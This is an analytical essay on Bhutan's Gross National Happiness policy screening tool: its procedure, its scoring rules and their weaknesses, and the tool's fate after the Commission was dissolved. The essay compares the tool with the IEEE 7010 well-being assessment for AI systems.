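# Bhutan's policy screening tool as a model for assessing AI systems before deployment

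## How Bhutan screens policies before approving them

The Gross National Happiness (GNH) Policy Screening Tool is a scored checklist that Bhutan introduced in 2008 for draft government policies. A group of officials and outside participants rates a draft's likely effect on about two dozen aspects of well-being, such as equity, stress, pollution and time with family. The ratings go to the people who decide whether the draft moves on to the Cabinet. The GNH Commission, a central planning body, ran the screening until the government dissolved the commission in October 2022. A companion, the Project Screening Tool, contains similar checklists for single projects.

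Gross National Happiness (GNH) is Bhutan's stated aim of development. *Interpreting the GNH Determinants From Health Policy Perspective*, a 2017 guide for health officials by Sithey, Sharma and colleagues, dates the idea to 1972 and describes it as a balance between material and non-material values. The Centre for Public Impact explains that the Bhutanese idea of happiness covers many sides of life besides a person's own sense of well-being, and includes concern for others. The government first divided GNH into four pillars (the economy, culture, the environment and good governance) and later into nine domains. *GNH Screening Tool* (Penjore, 2008), the manual that introduced the checklist, lists the nine as health, education, living standards, ecological diversity and resilience, good governance, cultural diversity and resilience, community vitality, psychological well-being and time use.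 Karma Tshiteem, the Commission's secretary, called the first five conventional and said that most governments ignore the other four, in an interview with Batra for the magazine Down To Earth (*Bhutan*). His favourite example was time use. He argued that Americans had become richer than the French only because they work longer hours, and that a planner who looks at income alone will miss the time they gave up to earn it.

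Ex ante assessment means judging the likely effects of something before anyone approves or launches it. The most familiar example is environmental impact assessment: a company that wants to build a dam or open a mine must first study how the work would affect rivers, wildlife and neighbours, and an authority reads the study before deciding whether to grant permission. The equivalent for policies and plans is called strategic environmental assessment. Bhutan had a working system for projects by 2012, but *Towards environmental assessment of policy in Bhutan* (2012), a conference paper, described a government drafting so many policies at once that it had neither the staff nor the time to give each one a full strategic assessment. A checklist that fifteen people can fill in after a few days' reading is far less work for a small civil service, though like every ex ante method it has the weakness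 that people are scoring predicted effects.

An AI system is, roughly, software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Deploying it means putting it into use with real people or real tasks. The decision usually involves a developer, which builds the system and judges it fit to release, and a deployer, which uses it. The deployer might be a hospital that drafts discharge letters with a language model it bought, or a welfare office that uses one to sort claims. The developer and deployer may be the same organisation. Some uses need a regulator's approval first, as with software that counts as a medical device. In many others, the developer and deployer decide for themselves, perhaps after writing an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured account of how an automated system is likely to affect people. Unlike most draft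 policies, a single AI system can also be put into use many times, in settings its developer never had in mind.

Bhutan is a reasonable place to look for evidence on whether a scored checklist, filled in before launch, could govern AI systems. Its government screened policies this way for some fourteen years, including for effects that are hard to measure, like stress or the strength of family life. Many of the effects people fear from AI are just as hard to measure. But a checklist's effect depends on who fills it in, when they do it, and whether anybody has to act on the result. In Bhutan, the procedure around the checklist determined all three.

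### From concept note to Cabinet

Bhutan has drawn up five-year development plans since 1961, and it set up a Planning Commission about a decade after the first. In 2008, the year of its first elected government, it renamed that body the Gross National Happiness Commission. The prime minister chaired it and the finance minister was vice-chair, according to *Towards environmental assessment of policy in Bhutan*. The other members were the government's secretaries, the civil servants who head the ministries. A permanent secretariat did the daily work, and its Research and Evaluation Division handled draft policies. The secretariat's staff reviewed and screened the drafts, and the Commission's members endorsed them.

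The written rules date from 2008. The 2014 version, the Gross National Happiness Commission's *Protocol for Policy Formulation*, covers every new or revised public policy, whoever proposes it, with exceptions for a Royal Command and for "national exigencies". It does not define an exigency or specify who decides when one exists.

A policy began with a concept note. The proponent, usually a ministry, had at most five pages (three, according to the protocol's annex) to describe the problem and its root causes, what would happen if the government did nothing, where existing laws fell short, and the main costs and benefits of acting. It also had to list the people it meant to consult and explain how the policy might help or harm Gross National Happiness (GNH), along with concerns such as gender, poverty and climate. Notes had to reach the secretariat by the last week of October. The secretariat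 had to send them to the Cabinet with comments by the last week of December, and the Cabinet had to answer by the last week of January. Only then could the proponent start drafting. The Cabinet thus decided twice, first on whether to have a policy on the matter at all. A ministry that missed the October deadline presumably had to wait for the next round.

Officials added the concept note to the original design to change how ministries dealt with environmental concerns. Earlier rules already required ministries to consult others and to build these concerns into their drafts. *Towards environmental assessment of policy in Bhutan* reports that in practice ministries nearly always just identified possible harms and reduced them, and generally did even that only because another agency had pressed them. The Research and Evaluation Division wanted ministries to consider the environment earlier,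 while they could still choose a different goal, so it made them write down opportunities and alternatives before drafting began. The checklist was used later, when the draft was nearly finished.

When drafting a policy, the proponent had, at a minimum, to consider all the policy alternatives, incorporate the cross-cutting concerns, consult everyone the policy might affect, and check for conflicts with existing law. It then sent the draft to the secretariat with a report that listed the organisations it had consulted and the controversies they had raised. Sithey and colleagues write that the Commission also circulated drafts to all the relevant sectors and put them online for the public. According to World Bank data on how governments make rules, however, Bhutan did not publish the comments it received on proposed regulations, and ministries did not report on the results of consultation,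 so outsiders had little means of telling whether their comments had been considered.

After the Research and Evaluation Division had commented and the proponent had revised the text, the draft went to screening. Here the Gross National Happiness Commission set out the arrangements in some detail:

- The proponent and the secretariat first met to discuss how relevant certain GNH indicators were to the policy in question.
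- They then applied the tool in two separate exercises, one run by the proponent and one by the secretariat.
- At least 15 people took part, from a mix of backgrounds. They had to include the proponent's gender officer, environment representatives and important stakeholders from outside.
- Participants received the draft and the tool a few days ahead, and each scored individually.
- The proponent handed in every individual score sheet as well as the combined result, with reasons for the scores and measures to reduce any harm.

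In the tool's early days, Penjore imagined an ad hoc committee of qualified experts, with one seat each for the agency concerned, the Gross National Happiness Commission and the Centre for Bhutan Studies, the research institute that designed the tool. His worked examples have seven evaluators in one case and four in another. By 2011 the Commission was recommending a diverse group of at least 10 to 15, and the 2014 rules required at least 15. The panel had shifted from specialists towards interested parties, although Sithey and colleagues, writing three years later, describe a single independent committee of 15 members that the Commission appointed.

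The double screening is the most interesting feature for anyone thinking of copying the procedure. A proponent has an incentive to score its own draft favorably, and the secretariat's separate screening gives the Commission a second score to compare. The individual score sheets also show whether a favorable average hides serious concerns among a few participants. However, the protocol has no rule for cases where the two screenings disagree. The proponent had a say in the opening meeting on relevance, but the protocol leaves unclear whether an indicator that both sides considered irrelevant was then dropped from the scoring or kept and given a neutral score.

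The draft and the scores then went to the Commission. The proponent presented the policy, but the secretariat presented the screening results, so a ministry could not give its own interpretation of them. The Commission could decide at once or set up a task force with a deadline to look further. It could endorse the draft as it stood, endorse it subject to revisions, ask for more review, or issue other directives. Once the secretariat had checked that the revised text took account of the Commission's directives, the proponent submitted the policy to the Cabinet for approval.

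If a draft had undergone major revisions, the Cabinet could order a further review, a second application of the screening tool, or a complete rerun of the protocol before approving it. The Cabinet was not required to do any of these, and the text does not define how large a revision must be to count as major. These options applied only to drafts. A ministry that wanted to change an approved policy had to begin again with a concept note, because the protocol covered revisions as well as new policies.

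After a policy was approved, the agency in charge had to submit an action plan with a budget, a timetable and indicators of success, and agree with the secretariat on how to monitor the policy. The Commission was to evaluate policies after adoption and use the findings to refine them. The protocol has no step in which evaluators return to the original score sheets, so it provides no routine way to learn whether predictions, such as less stress, were right.

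### Could a low score stop a policy?

There is little dispute that policies must be screened. Sithey and colleagues call screening a mandatory step, and the 2014 protocol allows only the two exceptions. People close to the tool have given different answers about how binding the result is.

Early descriptions of the tool made passing the assessment a condition of approval. According to the summary of Penjore's manual, "Only those policies and projects that passed the assessment will be approved." To pass, a proposal had to reach the neutral threshold, a total equal to three points for every variable on the list. In the manual's worked example, a hypothetical assessment of joining the World Trade Organization, the policy gets 61.75 points against a threshold of 69, and Penjore concludes that it "is not approved". The Gross National Happiness (GNH) Commission used similar language in slides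 that its secretary presented in 2011. The slides state that the tool's objective is to select policies that enhance GNH and reject those that harm it, and they give the score that a proposal had to beat "to pass".

Yet the Commission had stated in slides from 2010 that the tool was not the determining factor. Tshiteem said much the same when Batra asked him about press reports that a draft mineral policy had failed the screening and that officials found the criteria too subjective. He granted that the screening could be somewhat subjective, but said the tool was there to make sure that culture, community and the rest were discussed, and that elected leaders would make the decision and answer to voters for it. When Batra asked whether Bhutan screened every policy, even one for a small housing project, Tshiteem went further and said, "We see this tool as a tool to include, not reject, policies."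 He argued that a ministry writes a policy because there is demand for one, and that having no policy is worse than having an imperfect one. In the same reply, however, he reported that the prime minister had "categorically said" that policies that did not pass would be rejected.

Tshiteem ran the secretariat, so his description of the tool as a way to include things deserves weight. But he had also just been defending it against a charge of subjectivity, and a subjective score is easier to defend if it decides nothing. His description may still be compatible with the prime minister's position that failing policies would not get through. Sithey and colleagues describe a draft below the threshold as one that needs changes to reach the minimum, "or it will be rejected". On that account, a low score sent a draft back for revision, and the draft was rejected only if its proponent would not or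 could not revise it. A secretary who spent his days on those revisions could honestly describe the tool as Tshiteem did.

The 2014 protocol is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it. It sets no pass mark, and the Commission's four options do not include outright rejection. However, only policies the Commission has endorsed may go to the Cabinet, so a draft that never won endorsement would have gone no further. The Commission's endorsement bound the proponent, and the score was evidence for the people who gave or withheld it. At least under the 2014 wording, Bhutan had an advisory screen within a binding approval process, whereas under the wording of the 2008 manual the screen itself was binding.

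That approval may not have been very independent, since the prime minister headed both the Commission and the Cabinet. *Doing away with GNHC is fine but planning and policy vetting should*, a report in The Bhutanese on the Commission's dissolution, cites an unnamed source who praised the vetting as so thorough that the Cabinet had never overturned a policy that came through it. The vetting may have been that thorough, but one would also expect the Cabinet to approve a policy that the prime minister and the finance minister had already agreed to.

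Ministers could bypass the screening even though it was mandatory. The same source gave two examples of policies that political leaders announced without going through the process while the Commission existed. One was a four-country transport agreement with Bangladesh, India and Nepal, which could not get through Parliament. The other was a cut in the school starting age from six to five, which left some schools short of classrooms.

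### The Commission's end and the tool since 2022

The Commission was dissolved on 2 October 2022 as part of a wider reorganisation of the civil service. *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves* (Passang, 2022) reported that four of its six divisions joined the Ministry of Finance. The other two, the Perspective Planning division and the Research and Evaluation division, moved to the Cabinet Secretariat, into what is now the Office of Cabinet Affairs and Strategic Coordination. The division that had reviewed draft policies under the protocol therefore survived, in an office that serves the Cabinet directly. Research on GNH passed to the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies, which had designed the tool under an earlier name.

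Prime Minister Lotay Tshering told The Bhutanese that the reform did away with commissions and councils that had no basis in law, including the GNH Commission. Every ministry's policies had gone through the commission on their way to the Cabinet since 2008, but this arrangement rested on executive practice, so the executive could end it. One former senior official told the paper not to worry, since Bhutan had been through periods with and without a planning commission before. Others feared that politicians would now make policy without any vetting.

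The prime minister said a restructured Committee of Secretaries would vet policies in future. The resulting body is much smaller than the old Commission. The Bhutanese's *Cabinet gives more responsibilities to C4CS and meets once in 2 weeks* describes a committee of four coordinating secretaries, for governance, the economy, social affairs and security. It coordinates plans and policies across ministries, selects policies for evaluation and reviews the results, and the Cabinet has allowed it to approve some matters by itself. The newspaper did not list GNH screening among the committee's duties, and the *Civil Service Reform Act of Bhutan 2022*, in force since December 2022, does not provide for it either. The Act makes ministries responsible for formulating policies and leaves the vetting of drafts to other rules.

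The tool remained in place after the Commission was dissolved, at least on paper. Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process*, an undated article from after the dissolution, describes the protocol and the screening in the present tense, with 22 variables and a threshold of 66. It describes the Cabinet's new office as responsible for evaluation after adoption. Lecturers at the country's law school told the paper that policymakers should follow every step and keep refining the tool. But the article mentions reports of "challenges in executing the protocol", particularly since the Commission closed.

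It is harder to establish whether anyone scored a draft in 2025 or 2026. The Cabinet's office was working on policy, and by April 2025 it had briefed a committee of the upper house on gaps in social protection, according to the National Council of Bhutan's *Presentation by the Office of the Cabinet Affairs and Strategic Coordination (OCASC)*. In July 2025 the government adopted rules for public-sector data. The Cabinet Secretary's letter, *Approval of the National Data Governance Framework (NDGF)* (2025), answers a note that the National Statistics Bureau had dated one day earlier. The sentence granting approval says only that the framework "has been reviewed", which could mean a full GNH screening in the preceding months or a quick reading by officials. A framework also may not have counted as a policy under the protocol. A new energy policy that replaced four older ones the same year certainly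 would have. UNEP's summary of it, *National Energy Policy 2025* (2025), lists support for a "high-income GNH Economy by 2034" among its purposes. GNH was therefore still the government's stated aim, but this is not evidence that fifteen people scored the draft.

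## How the two tools score a proposal

Everyone who took part in a screening filled in the same form, which had a row for each of 23 variables. These included equity, which any finance ministry might use, and less familiar ones such as time with family. In each row the evaluator chose one of four boxes: 1 if the policy would do harm, 2 if the evaluator did not know the effect, 3 if it would have no real effect, and 4 if it would do good. The wording of the boxes differed from row to row, and Penjore gives it for every variable in the 2008 manual.

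| Score | Equity | Family | What should follow, according to the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will probably favour higher income groups more than lower ones | Will probably leave people fewer chances to spend time with family and friends | Reject the policy |
| 2 | Do not know the effects on different income groups | Do not know the effect on these chances | Review the policy |
| 3 | Should have no appreciable effect on income distribution | Should have little or no effect | Approve the policy |
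| 4 | Will probably favour lower income groups more than higher ones | Will probably give people more chances | Approve the policy |

The boxes record the direction of an effect but not its size. A mining policy that reduced workers' time with their children by a few hours a month would get a 1 for family, and so would one that kept workers in a distant camp for most of the year.

Small differences in wording could also change a score. In 2008 a policy got a 1 for stress if it would "probably" increase the number of people who felt stressed. The form in the Gross National Happiness Commission's 2011 slides drops "probably" and replaces the number of stressed people with levels of stress. An evaluator who thought harm likely but far from certain now had to choose between a 1 and a 2. A policy that made already anxious people more anxious would count as harmful under the new wording, but arguably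 not under the old one.

The order of the boxes is the least intuitive part of the design, because "do not know" scores one point below "no effect". Penjore intended this. He wanted ministries to admit where they did not know what a policy would do, and he wanted the policy to score lower as a result. In an ordinary approval, by contrast, an effect that nobody has studied tends not to come up.

The penalty gives a ministry some reason to do research. If an unknown effect is equally likely to be good or bad, a ministry that investigates can expect 2.5 points on that variable, against 2 for not knowing. But known harm scores lower still, so a ministry that already suspects harm has less reason to investigate. If it expects either harm or benefit, and thinks harm is more than two-thirds likely, it will score higher on average by not investigating. The easiest way to gain a point over "unknown"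 is to tick "no effect" without doing any research.

Written reasons were the main protection against that. Below the four boxes, the 2011 form has a space for the evaluator's reasons and another for mitigating measures, the second to be filled in after a score of 1 or 2. Penjore had asked for reasons only where relevant, but the 2014 protocol made them compulsory. With 22 variables and 15 people, one screening would produce 330 scores, each with a written reason. Asking for mitigation after a 2 is odd, because nobody can describe the effect to be mitigated, so the sensible entry was presumably a study, a trial or a plan to monitor the policy. A 3 also saved the evaluator some work, because it needed a reason but no mitigating measures.

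### Adding up the scores

The organisers add up all the evaluators' scores, divide by the number of evaluators, and compare the result with the neutral threshold of three points per variable. In an example of Penjore's, seven evaluators give a policy 420 points in total, an average of 60. The threshold for 23 variables is 69, so the policy falls nine points short.

The list of variables changed over the years, and the threshold changed with it:

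- The 2008 manual has 23 variables, a maximum of 92 points and a threshold of 69.
- The Gross National Happiness Commission's 2011 slides have 26 variables, a maximum of 104 and a threshold of 78. Tshiteem told Batra that these came from the 72 variables in the GNH index, the country's statistical measure of well-being.
- The version that Sithey and colleagues describe in 2017 has 22 variables, a maximum of 88 and a threshold of 66. It has separate variables for gender and land degradation, which the 2008 list lacked, and no longer has one for people's access to nature.

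Penjore treats the neutral score as enough to pass, as do Sithey and colleagues, but the 2011 slides require a score above it. This small difference matters for a policy with no effects on anything, because it scores exactly neutral.

Each variable counts equally, so domains with more variables have more weight. In the 2017 list, good governance has six variables and living standards four, while health, education and time use have one each. A policy that improved all six governance variables would gain six points over neutral. It could then lose two points each on health, education and time use and still reach 66. Penjore writes that GNH treats all domains or indicators as equally important, but it cannot do both when domains have different numbers of variables. He also allows some variables to get different treatment "if necessary", without specifying which ones or how.

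The same kind of trade is possible between any variables. Let n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ be the numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s on all the score sheets together. The total is n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ + 4n₄, and a neutral total would be 3(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄). Subtracting one from the other shows that a proposal passes when

n₄ ≥ n₂ + 2n₁.

For a policy to pass, the number of 4s must at least equal the number of 2s plus twice the number of 1s. The 3s have no effect. One benefit offsets one unknown, and two benefits offset one harm, regardless of their size. With 22 variables, a policy could pass even if every evaluator agreed that it would harm seven of them and benefit fourteen others. It could also pass with eleven benefits and eleven unknowns.

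This offsetting conflicts with the last column of the table. Penjore writes that if the score is 1, "the policy must be rejected". Read literally, this means a single 1 on any variable rules out a policy, whatever its total. Yet the next page of the manual gives the neutral score as the minimum for approval, and a policy with many 1s can reach it. The manual doesn't make clear how he meant the column. He may have meant it only to explain what each number stands for, since it directly follows the equity example, or he may have been referring to the evaluators' combined judgment on a variable, not one person's score.

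Both rules have an obvious fault. Under a literal veto, one pessimist among fifteen evaluators could block anything, and most worthwhile policies make something worse for somebody. Adding up the scores avoids this, but it counts any harm as at most two points below neutral. The choice of rule hardly matters for a policy with mostly bad effects. It changes the result when a policy does a lot of good and some definite harm, which is also when people are most likely to disagree about the policy.

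### An invented policy and a real one

Penjore's longer example is a hypothetical assessment of joining the World Trade Organization, separate from the officials' actual vote on membership. Four evaluators give it a total of 247 points, for a failing average of 61.75.

The scale stops at 4, but the first evaluator gives a 5 for access to the courts and a 6 for their effectiveness. Capping both at 4 takes three points off the total and lowers the average to 61.0. The policy fails either way, but the example shows how easily errors can get into an unchecked total.

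With the two scores capped, the sheets contain 23 fours, 27 threes, 29 twos and 13 ones. The policy would have needed 29 + 26 = 55 fours to offset the twos and ones and pass. Much of the shortfall comes from "do not know" answers. If the evaluators had put "no effect" instead, the average would have risen from 61.0 to 68.25, and membership would have missed the threshold by less than a point. The score therefore depends heavily on how evaluators choose between the two middle options on the scale.

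The averages also hide disagreement among the evaluators. On equity, the four evaluators gave a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4, for an average of 2.5. Four people who were all unsure whether the effect was neutral or unknown could produce the same average. On stress, three of the four expected harm. Nine of the 23 variables got a 1 from at least one evaluator, so a literal veto would have rejected the policy on each of those nine. The total score also rejects it, so the example doesn't show which rule should take precedence.

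In 2011 the Gross National Happiness Commission presented the results for a draft renewable energy policy that it and the Ministry of Economic Affairs had each screened. The policy scored 86.46 points in the ministry's exercise and 83.40 in the Commission's, both above the pass mark of 78. Five variables averaged below 3 in both exercises: equity, corruption, judicial equality, gender equality and stress. The policy passed, but the Commission wrote that these variables "need to be improved."

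The two totals were only about three points apart, but the averages for single variables suggest a sharper disagreement. In the Gross National Happiness Commission's exercise, eleven of the 26 variables averaged below 3, and one averaged only 1.40, which means at least six in ten evaluators gave it a 1. The charts do not label the variables, but exactly five positions are below 3 in both charts. If the slide names the five weak variables in the same order, the 1.40 is the score for corruption. The ministry's exercise produced an average of 2.93 for the same variable, according to the Commission's chart of the ministry's results. So most of the Commission's evaluators apparently expected the policy to create more opportunities for corruption, while the ministry's evaluators, on average, saw almost no problem.

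That seems to be how the conflict between the rules was resolved in practice. Business Bhutan describes the aim as a score of at least 3 on every variable, but a policy that falls short on some can still pass on its total, with a recommendation to mitigate the weak areas. This rule is softer than the manual's, and how much it protects people depends on whether anyone follows up on the recommendation.

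### What is a variable asking?

All of this assumes that evaluators mean the same thing by "family" or "culture". Sithey and colleagues wrote their guide because health officials could not assume this. Only one of the 22 variables is about health, so the guide defines all of them from a health planner's point of view and suggests questions to ask about a draft. They concede that interpretations can vary with the policy, sector, institution and time, and they hope to standardise them.

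The same variable can mean quite different things in the two tools. In the 2008 manual, family means opportunities to spend time with family and friends. In the guide, it covers family cohesion and values, and the sample question is whether a draft policy on human settlement leaves enough space for joint families to live together. A housing policy that provides larger flats an hour further from people's work would do well on the guide's question but badly on the manual's.

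It can be unclear whether a policy should score high or low on culture. The manual gives a 4 to a policy that helps people learn about or take part in cultural practices. The guide's question is whether promoting certain Bhutanese customs would put people off seeking health care. Sithey and colleagues give examples of both helpful and harmful customs. Custom encourages Bhutanese mothers to breastfeed for a long time, which is good for their children. But a study in the east of the country found that mothers would stop breastfeeding a child with diarrhoea for fear of making the illness worse. A campaign against the second custom might get a 4 for culture from a health official and a 1 from someone concerned with tradition. The two could agree on every fact about the campaign, and the average of 2.5 would hide their disagreement about how to score it.

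Other questions in the guide are about the text of a policy more than its effects. For spiritual pursuits, the guide has officials ask whether the proponent consulted the Central Monastic Body, the country's official Buddhist institution. For skills and learning, they ask whether the policy recognises that health literacy improves health. A ministry can satisfy these questions by holding a meeting or adding a sentence. The guide may include them because they are much easier to answer than a question about how people will spend their time in five years.

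The variables can still be useful. Under economic security, for example, the guide suggests a question about out-of-pocket spending, which is concrete and close to what the variable means. But an official in agriculture or mining could write an equally reasonable guide with different questions, and then a 3 from one ministry would not mean the same as a 3 from another. The sample questions are also mostly yes-or-no, and the guide gives no rule for turning the answers into a score from 1 to 4.

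### Separate checklists for projects

The Project Screening Tool deals with part of this problem by asking narrower questions. It uses the same four-point scale as the policy tool, which is one list for the whole government, but Penjore describes three kinds of project checklist: one for each of the nine GNH domains, one for each of ten ministries, and one for each sector. The Centre for Bhutan Studies had finished ten of the sector checklists by 2008. A project from a sector would have to pass all three kinds, and a project from a ministry would have to pass the domain and ministry checklists.

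The manual prints two of the checklists in full. The one for good governance has 31 items and the one for agriculture has 34, so by the usual rule their thresholds would be 93 and 102. If the ministry checklists were about as long, an irrigation scheme would have been scored on about a hundred questions, more than four times as many as a national policy, assuming only one domain checklist applied to it. The manual does not specify which of the nine applies to a given project. If only one did, a scheme screened for its ecological effects might never have been scored on family life.

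Narrow questions are easier to answer. An agronomist can give a decent estimate of whether a project will increase herbicide use, crop losses to wildlife or the area of fallow land. But narrow questions also leave more decisions about what is good to whoever writes the checklist, before any project is assessed. The agriculture checklist gives a project a 1 for favouring chemical fertiliser over manure, a 1 for favouring imported varieties over traditional crops, and a 1 for increasing the use of genetically modified seed. A project that raised yields by those means would gain one point over neutral for productivity and lose six on these three questions. An evaluator who thought the higher yields were well worth it could not express that in the scores.

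Four of the 65 printed items are also wrong. The judicial independence item describes a decrease at both ends of the scale, 1 and 4, as do the first two agriculture items, on traditional knowledge and institutions for managing natural resources. The item on stress among public servants gives a project the highest score for making them more stressed. A careful evaluator would see what the author meant, but mistakes this visible suggest that few people, if any, had tried to fill in the two forms before the manual was printed.

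Probably few people did so afterwards. Tshiteem told Batra that the government planned to screen both policies and projects but had so far screened only policies. The Commission did not want to stretch its resources before it had enough experience, and he thought policies mattered more.

The one report of later use, SDG16+'s *Bhutan's Gross National Happiness framework implements a holistic approach to progress*, states that the government has used the tool to evaluate projects, including a hydropower project. That statement includes no scores or result, and it is unclear whether evaluators used the project checklists or applied the policy tool to the hydropower project.

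Local governments had a simpler tool, the "GNH check". JICA's *Local Development Planning Manual*, a handbook for district and village-level officials from the 2008–2013 plan period, describes it as a discussion that two to seven people can complete in half an hour to an hour. They consider an activity, such as a road or a water supply, under four headings: poverty and disadvantaged groups, gender equality, the environment and culture. They ask who will benefit, what harm the activity might do and how to reduce it, but they give no scores. A later edition may have dropped the check, since the Commission wrote a new planning manual in 2014 and afterwards replaced that one too, according to BBS, the national broadcaster.

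In its *Public Private Partnership Manual* (2019), Bhutan's Ministry of Finance also uses the name "project screening tool" for a spreadsheet, unrelated to GNH, that sorts projects the government might build with private companies. Officials first answer four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law allows private companies to take part, and a single "no" eliminates the project. They then score the remaining projects from 0 to 3 on each of the other questions, up to a total of 54. This avoids the contradiction in Penjore's manual, because officials know in advance which failures eliminate a project and which ones a good score elsewhere can offset. Environmental, social and safety problems are in the scored part, so a project can make up for them.

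The *Public Investment Management (PIM) Handbook and Procedures* (2026), from Bhutan's Ministry of Finance, sets out the current rules for public projects in general. Officials rate each large project from 1 to 3 on twenty weighted criteria. Alignment with national plans and financial viability carry the most weight, at 10 out of 100 each, and environmental and climate impact carries 6. No criterion covers stress, family or the use of time, and culture appears only as a checkbox on the initial concept note. Missing information lowers a project's rating even more than it does under the GNH tool. A project with no environmental study gets the lowest rating, the same as one whose study the authorities have rejected. Projects also need environmental clearance and land approval before they can join the list from which the government funds them, and high scores cannot make up for the lack of either.

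## The view that the checklist carries over once its questions are changed

Tshiteem told Batra that the screening tool would work in a country like India, though "the content will vary." Another country could adopt the framework and add criteria its own people cared about. He granted that this would be harder in a larger, more diverse country, but thought the nine domains mostly described what people everywhere have in common. Within psychological well-being, for instance, he called only spirituality and the consideration of suicide particularly Bhutanese.

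He was talking about countries, but his reasoning extends easily to AI. A government or company would keep the four boxes, the panel and the threshold, and rewrite the rows to cover the ways an AI system might affect people.

Bhutan's own officials changed the list of variables more than once but kept the four-point scale, and the project checklists apply that scale to questions as different as herbicide use and judicial independence. Marsden, in *Notes from Bhutan*, reports 19 versions for different kinds of project, from media to health, after talking to Sangay Dorji, who had worked on the GNH programme for over a decade. Officials seem to have used few of the project checklists, so the checklists are evidence that people can rewrite the questions, but much weaker evidence that the answers would be any good. Still, if the same scale can be used for both a mineral policy and an irrigation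 scheme, there is no obvious reason it couldn't be used for a chatbot.

A second argument is that Bhutan's questions would catch effects that people who assess AI tend to miss. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that most approaches to responsible AI concentrate on a narrow set of concerns, largely bias and transparency. A system can be fair and well explained and still make people's lives worse. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a report from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, gives the example of a team that let wheelchair users try a smart wheelchair. Some were delighted to get around more easily, but others expected to have less contact with people and feel more isolated.

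*Enhanced well-being assessment* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a company builds an AI assistant that suggests games, stories and online content to help parents teach and entertain their children. The assistant could help disadvantaged families a lot, but it might also reduce the time parents spend with their children. Anyone filling in Bhutan's row on time with family would have to consider this effect, which a bias test would not reveal.

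### From Bhutan to an engineering standard

Some of the people who brought well-being into AI ethics knew Bhutan's work well. The Happiness Alliance, a non-profit in Seattle, worked with Kunzang Lhamu of the GNH Commission to make a version of the screening tool for use in the United States. Laura Musikanski, who runs the Alliance, and John C. Havens, the executive director of IEEE's ethics initiative, co-chaired the committee responsible for the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Havens also sat on the Alliance's advisory board. At a Harvard event on GNH, recorded in Harvard Divinity School's *Gross National Happiness Conference Panel Two*, he said he first found out about happiness "beyond a mood" because of Gross National Happiness.

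The chapter cites the Bhutanese tool only in a reading list, which follows a discussion of what AI designers could borrow from existing models, including models from government policy. IEEE recommends exploring such models as a basis for a standard on well-being metrics, and names the project that became that standard, IEEE 7010. The last item on the list is "Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Policy Screening Tool", listed under Karma Ura, president of the Centre for Bhutan Studies. The discussion doesn't describe the tool or explain what to take from it. A supplement, IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, describes two other Bhutanese products: the GNH index and a business certification programme that the Centre launched in 2018.

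IEEE published the standard in May 2020 and names Musikanski as chair of the working group (IEEE, 2020). But her paper *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (Musikanski, 2020) traces the standard to the well-being chapter and to a 2017 event at the European Parliament about judging AI by its effects on people and the planet as well as by profit. It doesn't mention Bhutan. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), an account of the standard by members of its working group, mentions GNH once, as an example of a national index. Ten of the standard's twelve domains also match that paper's description of how the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides up well-being.

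The documents therefore show that people behind the standard knew of Bhutan's tool and thought it worth reading, but not that the working group based the standard on it.

### How an IEEE 7010 assessment works

The core of the standard is a well-being impact assessment. Schiff and colleagues divide it into five activities:

1. The organisation writes down what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it could affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. It then interviews users and other affected people or holds focus groups with them. For a school product, this would mean pupils, teachers, parents and administrators.
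2. It chooses indicators and puts them together in a dashboard. For each one it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain it belongs to and any changes made to it.
3. It plans what data to collect and how, then takes a baseline from users, from others affected and from similar groups of people. It collects the data again once people have been using the system.
4. It compares the new data with the baseline and with the other groups, and uses the results to improve the system.
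5. It repeats the cycle, with better indicators and better data each time.

The twelve domains are affect (people's positive and negative feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. The standard contains sample indicators for each, drawn from established research. In an example from *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, a developer might decide that the environment matters for its system and look specifically at increases in air pollution. All of Bhutan's nine domains except time use have a rough counterpart among the twelve, and some of time use could come under work or community.

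The organisation that develops, deploys or buys a system carries out the assessment itself. It can start at any point, from the first idea for the system to a product already on sale. IEEE had suggested appointing a lead person or ombudsman to take charge of well-being.

The standard is voluntary. IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which sets out what an adopting organisation should do. That is stronger than a guide, which describes what the organisation can do, and weaker than a full standard, which sets out what it must do. Schiff and colleagues hope that governments will use the assessment when awarding grants or checking compliance with regulations. They also suggest that following it could reduce a company's liability, but others would have to create all these incentives.

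The standard differs greatly from Bhutan's screening. Schiff and colleagues describe checklists for its tasks, but no total score, pass mark or outside body that must approve the result, and nothing like the Commission's separate screening of the same draft. A company could find that its product made users lonelier, record this on its dashboard and keep selling it. The standard leaves much of the response to the organisation, on the grounds that the right response depends on the product and its effects.

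Bhutan's ministries had less freedom. At the same Harvard event, Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, who had helped set up a workshop in Bhutan's capital, said that the GNH office was "feared like the IRS", the American tax authority, because its staff came in, measured things and expected answers. He was partly joking, but people would be unlikely to say this about a voluntary engineering standard.

In other respects IEEE 7010 is the better method. Bhutan's evaluators only predicted effects, whereas an organisation that follows the standard measures what happened to people and compares them with similar people. This is closer to Bhutan's GNH index than to its screening tool. Marsden compares the index to a rear-view mirror, useful for seeing what went wrong but not for making a decision now. So even if Bhutan did influence the standard, the standard's working group kept the measurement of well-being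 but left out the screening that could hold up a proposal.

There is little public evidence of how the assessment works in practice. In 2020 Schiff and colleagues wrote that no case studies existed yet, and they offered hypothetical ones about self-driving cars and healthcare robots. OECD's *IEEE 7010-2020* is an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and it does not show that anyone has applied the standard. IEEE 7000, a sister standard on ethical concerns in system design, has at least one named user. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes applying it to an education project.

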